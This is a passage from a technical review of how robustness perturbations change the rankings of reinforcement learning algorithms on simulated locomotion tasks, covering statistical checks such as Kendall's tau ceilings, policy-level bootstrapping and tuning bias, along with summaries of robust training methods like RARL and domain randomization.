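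Statisticians call the inflation of the top score the winner's curse. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test for language models, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that this score was inflated by 0.9 percentage points and that each leader had about a 30% chance of keeping first place on a new sample of tasks. The same selection effect occurs in locomotion, though the uncertainty there comes mostly from the training seeds rather than from the choice of tasks, as it does in SWE-bench Verified.

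### Ranking twice at severity zero

The ten-algorithm example suggests a control. Before asking whether a perturbation changes the ranking, the tester should find out how well the nominal ranking agrees with itself:

1. Train every algorithm on two separate batches of seeds.
2. Rank the algorithms by nominal return in each batch and calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings.
3. Rank the second batch by perturbed return and calculate tau between that ranking and the first batch's nominal ranking.
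4. Treat the tau from step 2 as the ceiling for the tau in step 3. Only a shortfall below it is evidence that the perturbation changed the order.

For ten equally good algorithms the ceiling is zero on average. When the algorithms really differ, it depends on how large the differences are compared with the noise. If the true returns are normally distributed with standard deviation T, and each measured average has standard error s, the expected agreement is

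τ = (2/π) × arcsin(T² / (T² + s²))

With s = 300, this gives:

| Spread of true returns (T) | Expected τ between two nominal rankings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.33 |
| 600 | 0.59 |
| 900 | 0.71 |
| 1,500 | 0.82 |

If the true returns have a spread of 600, the tau between the nominal ranking and its own repeat is only 0.59. The perturbation may therefore have changed almost nothing, even if the tau between the nominal and perturbed rankings is as low as 0.55.

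The comparison in step 3 has to use different seeds from the first nominal ranking. Most robustness tests run the same policies with and without the perturbation, so luck can carry over from one ranking to the other. A policy that runs well because of a lucky seed may keep some of its advantage on a slippery floor. That raises the agreement between the rankings, possibly above the ceiling, and can hide a real change in the order of the algorithms.

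The ceiling is only a practical guide. A perturbation that widens the true gaps between algorithms can produce a clearer ranking than the nominal test, and agreement may then exceed the ceiling. Repeating the perturbed ranking also helps, because a ranking that doesn't agree with its own repeat can't be expected to agree with another. Averaging over many random splits of the seeds into two batches makes the estimated ceiling less dependent on any one split, but it can't make up for having few algorithms.

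A large study of policies trained on fixed data indicates how closely rankings can agree in a well-funded comparison. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) built one ranking from the best quarter of their hyperparameter settings and another from independently seeded runs. Tau between the two rankings was 0.94 with one summary score and 0.83 with another, so about 3% and 8% of pairs changed order. Those rankings combined results from dozens of datasets, so the agreement achievable on one locomotion task with five seeds will usually be lower.

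### Bootstrapping a reversal

The repeat ranking tests the whole leaderboard. For a particular pair of algorithms, a bootstrap can show how strongly the data support a reversal. Suppose algorithm A has a higher nominal return than B but a lower return under a perturbation, and each algorithm has ten seeds. Each seed gives one policy, with an average nominal return and an average perturbed return.

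1. Draw ten of A's policies at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep both returns for each policy drawn. Do the same for B.
2. Subtract B's average from A's, for nominal return and again for perturbed return.
3. Count a reversal if A is ahead on nominal return and behind on perturbed return.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the share of draws that show a reversal.

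If A leads by 300 points nominally and trails by 300 under the perturbation, and both differences have a standard error of 200, each difference has the right sign in about 93% of draws, and both do in about 87%. The evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than the evidence for either gap alone.

Keeping each policy's two returns together preserves any correlation between them. Drawing seeds for algorithms A and B in pairs is useful only if the same seed number tends to raise or lower both algorithms' returns. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds this kind of correlation in simulations where competing systems share the same random events. The correlation is probably weak when PPO and SAC start from different networks and soon collect different data.

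The bootstrap has to draw policies and not episodes. With σ = 670 and a standard deviation of 500 between episodes of the same policy, the standard error for five seeds and m episodes per policy is

√(670²/5 + 500²/(5m))

With five policies, the standard error is 308 at ten episodes per policy and 300 at 1,000. The extra episodes barely help because they only make the estimates for the same five policies more precise, and give no information about what a sixth seed would produce. Treating all 5,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of about 12, which is 25 times too small and would make almost any difference look conclusive. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, instead averaged 100 episodes into a single score for each training run and resampled the runs. Episodes are the right unit only when the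 claim is about one trained policy.

The same reasoning applies to test simulators drawn at random from an uncertainty set. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of a result about memory in grid-world tasks, used 64 test maps. For one of its networks, the choice of maps added so much uncertainty that no number of seeds could bring the total uncertainty within five percentage points. Extending a result to the whole uncertainty set may therefore take more simulators as well as more seeds.

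Three seeds are too few for a bootstrap because they allow only ten different resamples. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs and good with ten, but they pooled runs from 26 Atari games and warn that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs.

Choosing which pair to test can bring back the winner's curse. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, and the most striking reversal among them will often be partly luck. Naming the pair in advance, or finding it in one batch of seeds and testing it in another, is safer. Bootstrapping the original data doesn't solve the problem. In the ten-algorithm example, the resamples are drawn from data that give the leader an inflated score of 4,460, so it comes first in far more than one in ten of them. Xu and colleagues correct for this by drawing smaller resamples, about 270 tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench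 Verified. Five or ten seeds are too few to shrink the resamples much.

### Unequal steps and unequal tuning

Running more seeds cannot correct a comparison in which one algorithm had better training conditions. Zhao and colleagues followed a PPO run on Walker2d in which longer training alone raised nominal return while perturbed return fell. Researchers who train two algorithms for different lengths might attribute that pattern to the algorithms rather than to training length.

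Training every algorithm for the same number of steps can also be unfair, because PPO needs more interaction with the simulator than TD3 or SAC. Rahn and colleagues trained PPO for 60 million steps and the other two for one million so that performance would be comparable. The best solution is to save checkpoints throughout training and plot each algorithm's nominal and perturbed return against the number of steps. Readers can then check whether the reversal appears both at equal steps and at equal nominal return.

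Tuning can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO had an average return of 2,201 on HalfCheetah with a small network and −1,180 with a larger one. Three implementations of DDPG with the same network sizes averaged 5,579, 2,845 and 850. Omi and colleagues found that IQL overtook BCQ once both were properly tuned. In 92% of their combinations of algorithm and dataset, returns varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the algorithms' ranking took longer to settle.

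Unequal tuning also produces a winner's curse that favors the algorithm with more settings tried. Suppose two algorithms are equally good and their settings make no real difference. If a researcher tries 50 settings for one and five for the other, and each setting's score has a standard error of 300 points, the best scores will be inflated by about 2.25 and 1.16 standard errors on average. The first algorithm will appear to lead by about 330 points. To remove the inflation, the researcher has to retrain both algorithms with their chosen settings on fresh seeds.

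Researchers should tune every algorithm with the same number of trials and the same criterion. If they tune a robust method on perturbed return and its baseline on nominal return, the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the criterion.

### Reporting only the best seed

Choosing the best seed favours algorithms with variable results and can create a reversal that the averages don't show. Suppose algorithm A's nominal return averages 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000 between seeds, and B's averages 4,500 with a standard deviation of 300. A perturbation lowers each algorithm's return by 1,000 on average, and within each algorithm, a seed's nominal return doesn't predict its perturbed return. The researcher trains ten seeds of each algorithm and keeps the one with the highest nominal return from each set.

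| | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return, all seeds | 4,000 | 4,500 | B |
| Perturbed return, all seeds | 3,000 | 3,500 | B |
| Nominal return, best seed | 5,540 | 4,960 | A |
| Perturbed return, same seed | 3,000 | 3,500 | B |

B is better in both conditions, but comparing only the best seeds makes A appear to lead until the robot changes. This effect is smaller if some of those seeds' luck carries over to the changed robot.

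Reporting the highest score reached during training can also change a ranking. The published score for CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum, and it appeared to beat the score of another algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, DER came out far ahead of CURL.

Someone who needs only one policy may reasonably train ten and keep the best. If the robot is likely to change, it makes sense to choose the policy by its return in one set of perturbed simulators and then measure its return in another set.

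## What happens to the ranking of algorithms trained without disturbances

An algorithm that trains only in the nominal simulator never encounters a heavier body or a weaker motor, so any robustness its policies have is a by-product of training for return. In published comparisons of such algorithms, the top-ranked algorithm often changes under perturbation. Less evidence supports the stronger claim that the algorithms with the highest returns are usually the least robust.

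### The negative correlations of 2019

Zhao and colleagues trained TRPO, PPO and DDPG for four million steps on Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah and two tasks that involve balancing one or two poles on a cart. They also trained variants of PPO with a smaller network, an added linear controller, an entropy bonus (which encourages random actions) or an adversary that disturbed the sensor readings. They used 12 seeds per algorithm on each task and averaged each test result over 20 episodes per policy.

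The tests covered noise in the sensor readings (observation noise), in the motor commands (action noise) and in physical parameters such as mass, friction and wind (environment noise), along with lasting shifts in those parameters (domain shift). The score for each was the area under the return-severity curve. On Walker2d, the three standard algorithms scored as follows:

| Disturbance | PPO | TRPO | DDPG |
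|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 966 | 895 | 544 |
| Action noise | 846 | 1,296 | 1,115 |
| Environment noise | 2,141 | 2,654 | 1,551 |
| Domain shift | 2,114 | 2,648 | 1,929 |

PPO has the highest average when noise affects the sensors and the lowest when it affects the motors. Across the three locomotion tasks, TRPO leads in eight of the 12 combinations of task and disturbance, and PPO and DDPG lead in two each. On the pole-balancing tasks, PPO leads in seven of eight. No algorithm was consistently the most robust, and some of these leads are small compared with the variation between seeds. With observation noise on HalfCheetah, for example, the three averages are 1,030, 1,046 and 1,153, and the standard deviations between seeds range from 134 to 445. The tables give no nominal returns for TRPO or DDPG, so we can't tell how far the nominal ranking changed.

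The claim about high returns comes from seven variants of PPO. For each task and disturbance, the researchers calculated the correlation between the variants' training returns and their areas under the test curve:

| Disturbance | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | One pole | Two poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | −0.760 | −0.203 | −0.946 | −0.132 | −0.033 |
| Action noise | −0.722 | −0.346 | −0.843 | −0.584 | −0.732 |
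| Environment noise | −0.457 | −0.473 | −0.046 | −0.665 | 0.025 |
| Domain shift | −0.424 | −0.415 | −0.477 | −0.630 | 0.324 |

Eighteen of the 20 correlations are negative. Zhao and colleagues concluded that anyone who chooses an algorithm by its training return will often pick the least robust one.

Each correlation is based on only seven points, though, so it has to exceed 0.754 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Only three of the 20 do: observation noise and action noise on HalfCheetah, and observation noise on Walker2d. The 95% interval for the Walker2d correlation runs from about −0.02 to −0.96. Since 20 tests should produce one significant result by chance on average, a stricter threshold is appropriate. Dividing the 5% by 20 raises it to about 0.93, and only the HalfCheetah correlation of −0.946 passes.

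The consistent sign is more persuasive than any single value. The 20 cells aren't independent, because the four for each task use the same seven training returns. If they were independent, and positive and negative values were equally likely, 18 or more negatives would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. Treating each task as one result leaves five results, all negative on average, which would happen about once in 32 tries under the same assumptions. Even the tasks aren't fully independent, because the same modifications to PPO appear in all of them. The plotted comparison also represented each variant by the seed with the best training return, which can make a high scorer look fragile through luck alone. The researchers report similar results for averages over seeds.

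Another problem is that training return differs from nominal return. On Walker2d, standard PPO had a training return of 3,129, but its policies averaged about 3,724 in noise-free tests. PPO chooses actions partly at random while it trains, which probably explains much of the gap. The gap is much larger for PPO trained with noisy sensor readings, which scored 1,424 in training and 3,683 in noise-free tests. Its training return is less than half that of standard PPO, although their nominal returns are almost equal.

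Training with an adversary or with more random actions lowers the return recorded during training, and may also make the finished policy more robust. This could produce a negative correlation between training return and test score without any ranking reversal, because such a variant would have a low training return and a high test score even if its nominal return were as high as the other variants'. The correlations are therefore decent evidence against choosing algorithms by training return, but weaker evidence that higher nominal return goes with lower robustness.

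The study's other evidence, including the late fall in robustness in the PPO run described earlier, is consistent with overfitting. A smaller network has less capacity to fit the details of one simulator, and PPO with 16 units per hidden layer instead of 64 beat standard PPO on the test score in all 20 combinations of task and disturbance, though only slightly in several.

### A million episodes of ARCUS-H

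*ARCUS-H*, a much larger evaluation by Karim Zinebi, found a weak positive correlation of 0.24 between normalised return and stability in results posted in April 2026. It tested 51 combinations of eight algorithms and 12 tasks under eight kinds of stress, with ten seeds and 979,200 episodes in total. On average, a policy's rank by return differed from its rank by stability by 74.4 places.

A mean shift of 74.4 places sounds dramatic, but the list has 255 entries. If n entries are shuffled at random, the average shift is

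(n² − 1) / (3n)

which is 85 places for n = 255. The observed shift is a little smaller, as expected when two rankings agree slightly. In fact, a correlation of 0.24 between two normally distributed scores implies a shift of about 73 places, so the shift adds almost nothing to the correlation.

The post's headline figure is that return explains 3.7% of the variation in stability, but its own R² is 0.057, or 5.7%. That is the square of the 0.24 correlation and matches the figure in Zinebi's later abstract. The reported p-value of about 0.0001 also looks too small, because the calculation apparently uses 255 points, five for each of the 51 combinations of algorithm and task. Repeating a combination's return five times adds no information about return. With 51 independent points, a correlation of 0.24 would have a p-value of about 0.09 and a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.48.

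A stability score also differs from perturbed return. Zinebi's score combines five measures: competence, policy consistency, temporal stability, observation reliability and action entropy divergence. An episode apparently counts as a collapse when its score falls below a threshold based on the same run's undisturbed episodes. A policy that changes its gait in response to a weak motor might keep most of its return but score lower on policy consistency.

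One stress test, reward corruption, multiplies the reward by −1. This cannot affect a trained policy's behaviour, because the policy chooses its actions from sensor readings and never receives the reward. When a commenter in an *ARCUS-H* discussion pointed this out, Zinebi agreed that reward corruption belonged in a separate category. The main correlation in the first version of *ARCUS-H*, 0.14 between return and collapse rate, came from this test.

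The result is even harder to apply to a leaderboard because it pools 12 tasks, including Atari games, simple control problems and MuJoCo locomotion. In the first version, policies collapsed in 66–84% of cases on the MuJoCo tasks and 33–69% on the simple control problems. A pooled correlation therefore mixes differences between tasks with differences between algorithms, whereas a HalfCheetah leaderboard compares only algorithms.

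Under observation noise, SAC policies collapsed in 92.5% of cases and TD3 policies in 61.0%, on the same tasks and with the same training budget. An earlier round with 47 combinations gave 90.2% and 61.1%. Zinebi attributes SAC's higher rate to its entropy bonus and TD3's lower rate to the smoothing in its training, but the algorithms also differ in other ways, and the comparison does not isolate either feature. The results do suggest that two algorithms ranked close together on a leaderboard can differ a lot in their sensitivity to noisy sensors.

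### Six algorithms with faulty motors

Measuring how far a ranking changes requires nominal and perturbed returns for the same algorithms on the same task. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) reports both for six algorithms on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. PPO, SAC and TD3 learned by interacting with the nominal simulator. BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL are offline algorithms, which learn from recordings of earlier policies and stay close to the recorded actions. For the main comparison, the recordings came from well-trained policies.

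To imitate motor faults, the researchers multiplied the command to each joint by a factor that stayed the same for the whole episode. On Hopper and HalfCheetah the factors ranged from 0.7 to 1.3, and on Ant from 0.5 to 1.5. In the random test, the simulator drew the factors afresh for each episode. In the adversarial test, a search procedure looked for the combination of factors that lowered a particular policy's return the most, which makes the result an estimate of worst-case return. Each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes. The returns on HalfCheetah were:

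| Algorithm | Nominal | Random faults | Adversarial faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 11,713 | 9,034 | 1,227 |
| BCQ | 11,414 | 8,036 | 244 |
| IQL | 9,316 | 6,198 | 313 |
| SAC | 7,664 | 5,610 | 2,841 |
| TD3 | 7,076 | 5,801 | 3,713 |
| PPO | 6,822 | 6,579 | 5,985 |

PPO goes from last place to first under adversarial faults. It keeps 88% of its nominal return, while TD3+BC, the nominal leader, keeps 10%. Of the 15 pairs among the six algorithms, 13 change order, so Kendall's tau between the nominal and adversarial rankings is (2 − 13)/15 = −0.73. Under random faults, only four pairs change order, and TD3+BC stays first.

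The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

| Task | τ, random faults | τ, adversarial faults | Leader: nominal, random, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.73 | 0.47 | TD3+BC, TD3, TD3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | −0.73 | TD3+BC, TD3+BC, PPO |
| Ant | 0.87 | 0.73 | SAC, PPO, PPO |

Perturbations change the leader in five of the six comparisons, but most of the order can still hold, and five of the six rank correlations are positive. A leaderboard is fairly useful for ruling out the weakest algorithms, but its top algorithm would usually be the wrong choice for a robot with faulty motors.

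The HalfCheetah result is less general than a tau of −0.73 suggests. Nine of the 13 pairs that changed order pair an offline algorithm with one that learned in the simulator, so they largely repeat a single contrast. The offline algorithms' speed and fragility may also have come partly from their training data, which recorded policies that ran much faster than the PPO, SAC and TD3 policies in this study. Among PPO, SAC and TD3 alone, the order on HalfCheetah reverses completely under both kinds of fault. It stays the same on Hopper, and on Ant only PPO and SAC swap.

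The standard deviations in the study describe variation between test episodes, so they don't show how much another training seed would change these rankings.

On Hopper, the adversarial ranking mostly compares policies that fail. All six algorithms score between 282 and 487, well below the 1,000 points a policy would get for standing still through a full episode. TD3 ranks first, but its policy still falls early.

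Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline algorithms are more vulnerable than the others to both random and adversarial faults. For random faults on HalfCheetah, this is true of the share of return they keep but not of the return itself. The offline algorithms keep 72% of their average nominal return, compared with 83% for the other three, but their return after the fault is still higher (7,756 compared with 5,997). Under random faults, SAC keeps a smaller share of its return than TD3 on Hopper (62% compared with 79%) and HalfCheetah (73% compared with 82%), but a slightly larger share on Ant (70% compared with 65%). ARCUS-H, by contrast, found SAC consistently more fragile than TD3 under observation noise.

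### Recordings of weaker policies

A second experiment in the same study holds the algorithm constant. The researchers trained each offline algorithm again on "medium" recordings, which came from less well-trained policies, and repeated the tests. These are the nominal and adversarial returns:

| Task | Algorithm | Expert recordings | Medium recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,371 → 282 | 2,030 → 609 |
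| Hopper | TD3+BC | 3,597 → 424 | 1,969 → 741 |
| Hopper | IQL | 1,631 → 421 | 1,200 → 598 |
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 11,414 → 244 | 5,504 → 3,462 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3+BC | 11,713 → 1,227 | 5,739 → 3,568 |
| HalfCheetah | IQL | 9,316 → 313 | 5,364 → 2,814 |
| Ant | BCQ | 4,511 → −1,129 | 4,219 → 2,597 |
| Ant | TD3+BC | 4,715 → −1,209 | 4,194 → 1,206 |
| Ant | IQL | 4,175 → −1,503 | 3,527 → 1,329 |

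In all nine rows, the policy with the higher nominal return has the lower return under adversarial faults. These reversals are the most consistent in any of these comparisons, and a difference between algorithms cannot explain them. The pattern mostly disappears under random faults. Policies trained on expert recordings still do better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and those trained on medium recordings lead on Ant by only 95 to 259 points.

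Ayabe and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the recordings. Less consistent policies visit more positions and try more actions, so an algorithm that learns from them has data on what to do when the robot strays from its normal gait. Speed could also explain the difference, because on HalfCheetah the policies trained on medium recordings run about half as fast, and a slower gait may leave more room for error. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because variety and speed changed together. Speed alone is less convincing on Ant, where switching to medium recordings lowers BCQ's nominal return by only 6% and raises its return under adversarial faults by more than 3,700 points.

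The top-ranked algorithm also changed in comparisons on other robots. *MSK-Bench* (2026) tests algorithms on a simulated humanoid with 416 muscles and 22 tasks, including walking, jumping and catching. DynSyn-SAC had the highest average success rate (52.0%, against 48.4% for DepRL), but DepRL had the higher average robustness score (43.7, against 41.6). As with PPO and TRPO on Walker2d, the order depended on the type of disturbance. DepRL led under disturbed actions and altered dynamics, and DynSyn-SAC led under disturbed observations. The other two algorithms were far behind on both averages and stayed in the same order. For robot arms, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 in normal conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but lower when conditions changed during the task (70.1% against 73.8%).

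### A controller without sensors

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared deep reinforcement learning with a controller that receives no sensor readings. It moves each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm:

desired angle of joint i = aᵢ × sin(θ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here aᵢ sets the size of the joint's oscillation, bᵢ its centre, and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed during the swing half of a joint's cycle and at another during the stance half. The controller is open-loop because nothing the robot does affects the commands. A search procedure tried different values for about a dozen parameters and kept those that produced higher returns.

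Each method trained for one million steps with ten seeds. The comparison included ARS (augmented random search), which searches for good linear policies, and Swimmer, a task in which a jointed robot pushes itself through a fluid. The average nominal returns were:

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
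| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 |

The PPO entries for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including their standard errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. SAC is clearly the best algorithm overall, although DDPG beats it on HalfCheetah and the oscillators beat every other method on Swimmer. The oscillators' scores on Hopper and Walker2d are surprising, since both robots can fall over and the controller cannot detect when they are about to.

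Raffin and colleagues then tested the trained policies with a faulty sensor. They added noise to the first number in the observation, fixed it at zero, or fixed it at 5. SAC's performance dropped quickly, while PPO and ARS held up best among the methods that use sensors. The oscillators don't use sensors, so they were unaffected. SAC trained with noise on that one sensor learned to ignore it and performed much better under the noise. This suggests that a good gait didn't require the reading, although SAC trained without noise had come to depend on it.

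A controller unaffected by disturbances overtakes the leader only if the leader loses enough of its return. SAC would fall below the oscillators only after losing 53% of its nominal return on Walker2d, 69% on Hopper, 73% on Ant and 77% on HalfCheetah.

The fourth test applied a force of 5 newtons in a random direction about 50 times per episode. This time the oscillators' performance suffered too. A simplified equation shows why ignoring the sensors helps with noise and not with pushes. Let x be the robot's deviation from its normal gait, e the sensor error and d the effect of a push. A controller that corrects the measured deviation with strength k gives

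next x = (a − k) × x − k × e + d

Without correction, a deviation shrinks if a is below 1 and grows if a is above 1. Setting k to 0 removes the sensor error from the equation, but it also removes the correction and leaves the push. With a = 1.1 and k = 0, a deviation of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten steps. With k = 0.6, it shrinks to 0.001, but the sensor noise causes a constant wobble about 0.7 times as large as the noise itself.

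Open-loop control therefore works when the body and gait are stable enough to absorb small deviations by themselves. It protects against corrupted or delayed sensor readings, but it does not actively correct for a push, a heavier torso or a slippery floor, because those change the robot's motion directly. The protection from sensor faults is also limited, since a simple joint controller still needs the current joint angles to convert the oscillators' desired angles into torques. The researchers treated this controller as part of the simulated robot and did not disturb its measurements. On a physical robot, a broken joint angle sensor could affect the oscillators as well.

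### From simulator to quadruped

Raffin and colleagues also trained SAC and the oscillators in a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints, then ran the results on the physical robot. Neither method trained with varied physics or had a reward designed to encourage smooth movement. The average speeds over ten test episodes were:

| | Simulator | Physical robot | Share kept |
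|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 5% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 65% |

The SAC controller was almost 50% faster than the other controller in the simulator but barely moved on the real robot. The standard errors are at most 0.03 metres per second, so chance variation between episodes cannot explain the reversal. However, the comparison covers only two trained controllers, and another SAC seed might have transferred better or worse.

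SAC probably failed on the robot because its commands changed direction at high frequency, which produced jerky movements and could have damaged the motors. The simulator modelled the springs but not the dynamics of the motors, so rapid commands carried no penalty there. The oscillators can only produce smooth, rhythmic commands, which limits their speed in the simulator but also rules out the behaviour that failed on the robot. SAC was tested without the usual precautions for transfer, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can do with them.

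### Simple controllers tuned for speed

Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *ControlHarbor* against the idea, which the oscillators might suggest, that simple controllers are robust because they are simple. They asked AI coding agents, language models that write and run programs, to design controllers without neural networks for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. In one set of tasks, the controllers had to cover a fixed distance and reach at least 90% of the return of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The specification did not include robustness.

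On Hopper and Walker2d, the successful controllers were linear. They multiplied the sensor readings and a clock signal by fixed numbers that the agents found by search. The best one on Walker2d earned a return of 5,265, more than the competing TD3 policy's 4,701. But the linear controllers collapsed under almost every perturbation to the physics. A controller based on SIMBICON, a hand-designed walking method that uses foot placement to keep its balance, survived all four perturbations on Walker2d despite earning only 69% of TD3's return, while a linear controller that had matched TD3 survived none.

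The controller's design does not fully explain this result either. On Humanoid, the agents met the return target with SIMBICON and similar methods, but the robot fell when its motors were weaker or it was pushed. A method with good balance correction can still be fragile if its parameters are chosen only for speed.

The TD3 policies were fragile too. On Hopper, the reference policy earned 3,532 in the nominal simulator. Wei and colleagues then tested the policy in four versions with moderate perturbations, such as a 20% heavier torso or 20% weaker motors, using 40 different starting conditions for each. It stayed upright in every episode of one version, in 62% of episodes in another, and in none in the remaining two. TD3 is represented here by one public checkpoint per task, so the result applies only to those policies and cannot settle how TD3 compares with other algorithms.

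## Whether methods trained for robustness overtake the leaders

The algorithms in the previous section were trained without disturbances. Robust training methods add disturbances so that the policy copes better with a changed robot. If such a method leads both in the nominal simulator and on the changed robot, there is no ranking reversal. Several robust methods led in both conditions in their inventors' tests, but later comparisons have found smaller and less consistent advantages.

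### How disturbances enter training

Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest nominal return. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return over many simulators:

maximise over π: average of J(π, e), with simulator e redrawn for each episode

In domain randomization, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass or motor strength at the start of each episode and keeps them until the episode ends. The algorithm updates the policy as usual. In Chen and colleagues' locomotion setup for DR-SAC, the simulator multiplies gravity, the robot's morphology and its motor strength by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy does not observe these factors, so a gait that needs one exact body weight gets a lower average return than a gait that tolerates a range.

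RARL replaces the random draws with an opponent. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second policy, the adversary, to push the robot:

maximise over π the minimum over ν of J(π, ν)

Here ν is the adversary's policy. Training alternates between the two:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy to earn as much as it can while the adversary pushes.
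2. Hold the robot's policy fixed and train the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the robot's.
3. Repeat.

Pinto and colleagues reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a force at the foot that opposes the motion, so practice against an adversary's pushes should also prepare a policy for a different floor. On Hopper the adversary pushes the foot, and on HalfCheetah it pushes the torso and both feet. If the adversary never changed, the policy could overfit to one pattern of pushes. The tester sets the adversary's maximum force. If the force is too weak, the method reduces to ordinary training, and if it is too strong, the robot can never succeed and the policy learns nothing.

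ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) follows the same alternating scheme, but its adversary adds a small error to the sensor readings at every step instead of changing the physics. The policy responds to the false readings, while the robot moves according to its true state. ATLA-SA, a variant, adds a penalty on policies whose commands change a lot when the readings change a little. It also adds a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help the policy detect a persistent error.

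Randomization adds little computation, but the algorithm must solve a harder problem with the same amount of experience. Adversarial methods also train a second policy, and in RARL the simulator steps used to train the adversary do not directly improve the robot's policy.

### Higher return with no disturbance at all

Pinto and colleagues built RARL on TRPO and compared it with plain TRPO, using 50 seeds per task. These are the nominal returns of the best policy from each:

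| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL was 7% ahead of TRPO on HalfCheetah and 8% ahead on Walker2d. Its policies also held up better than TRPO's when the torso's mass or the floor's friction changed, so the ranking did not reverse.

Averaged over all 50 seeds, RARL had a higher nominal return than TRPO on Hopper too. The table has what looks like a small reversal because it shows only the best seeds. TRPO's best policy leads by 24 points in the nominal simulator, while RARL does better for most combinations of mass and friction.

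Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, reported similar gains with an adversary that interferes with motor commands. They tried two versions, both built on DDPG. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's command replaces the policy's with probability α. In the noisy version, which appears in the RRLS comparison as NR-MDP, the robot always carries out a blend:

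executed command = (1 − α) × policy's command + α × adversary's command

The probabilistic version resembles an occasional shove, and the noisy version resembles a constant opposing force, such as extra weight. The researchers tuned the settings on Hopper, searching a grid of five values of α, four ratios of policy updates to adversary updates and three ways of exploring, with five seeds per configuration. They chose α = 0.1 for both versions and kept the chosen settings for the other MuJoCo tasks. The search may have inflated the results on Hopper, but could not have done so on the other tasks.

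On most tasks, both versions beat DDPG with and without perturbations. The main exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings chosen on Hopper did not suit this task, or that the adversary was strong enough to stop the policy from ever balancing the pole.

Two of their experiments suggest why training against an adversary can raise return even when the adversary is absent. In one, they switched off DDPG's usual exploration noise, and the probabilistic version still beat the baseline on Hopper because the adversary's interruptions made the robot try enough new movements. In the other, they collected experience without the adversary but kept the robust update. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, so its benefit came mainly from the update, while the probabilistic version also needed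 the interruptions.

If part of the nominal gain comes from better exploration, the size of the gain should depend on how well the baseline explores by itself. This may be one reason the gains did not carry over to RRLS, where the baseline was TD3 and both RARL and NR-MDP had lower average-case scores than plain TD3.

### Putting the worst case in the critic

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, found a way to train for the worst case without an adversary. Their robot acts only in the nominal simulator. After each step, the method works out where the same command would have led in three versions of the simulator, such as three lengths of pole. It then trains the critic towards the least favourable result:

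target = reward + γ × min over the three versions of Q(next state)

Q is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The policy is trained using this pessimistic critic, so it tends to produce commands that work tolerably in all three versions. A softer variant uses the average instead of the minimum.

The researchers added this update to MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), another actor-critic algorithm, and ran each experiment five times. The worst-case version beat ordinary MPO on unseen perturbations in all nine tasks, and the softer one beat it in eight. They plotted the whole range of severities for two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, and on these both robust versions were also competitive in the nominal simulator.

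Two controls on those tasks strengthen the result. Ordinary MPO did no better with three times as many training episodes, so the robust method's advantage did not come from the extra simulated outcomes alone. Domain randomization over the same three simulators did clearly worse than the worst-case update. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this gap to the difference between adding varied data and preparing for the worst outcome.

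The tests favored the robust versions, though, because the nominal setting was always the smallest value in the uncertainty set and the test settings were above the largest. When the researchers moved the nominal setting closer to the test settings, ordinary MPO improved, but the robust version still matched or beat it.

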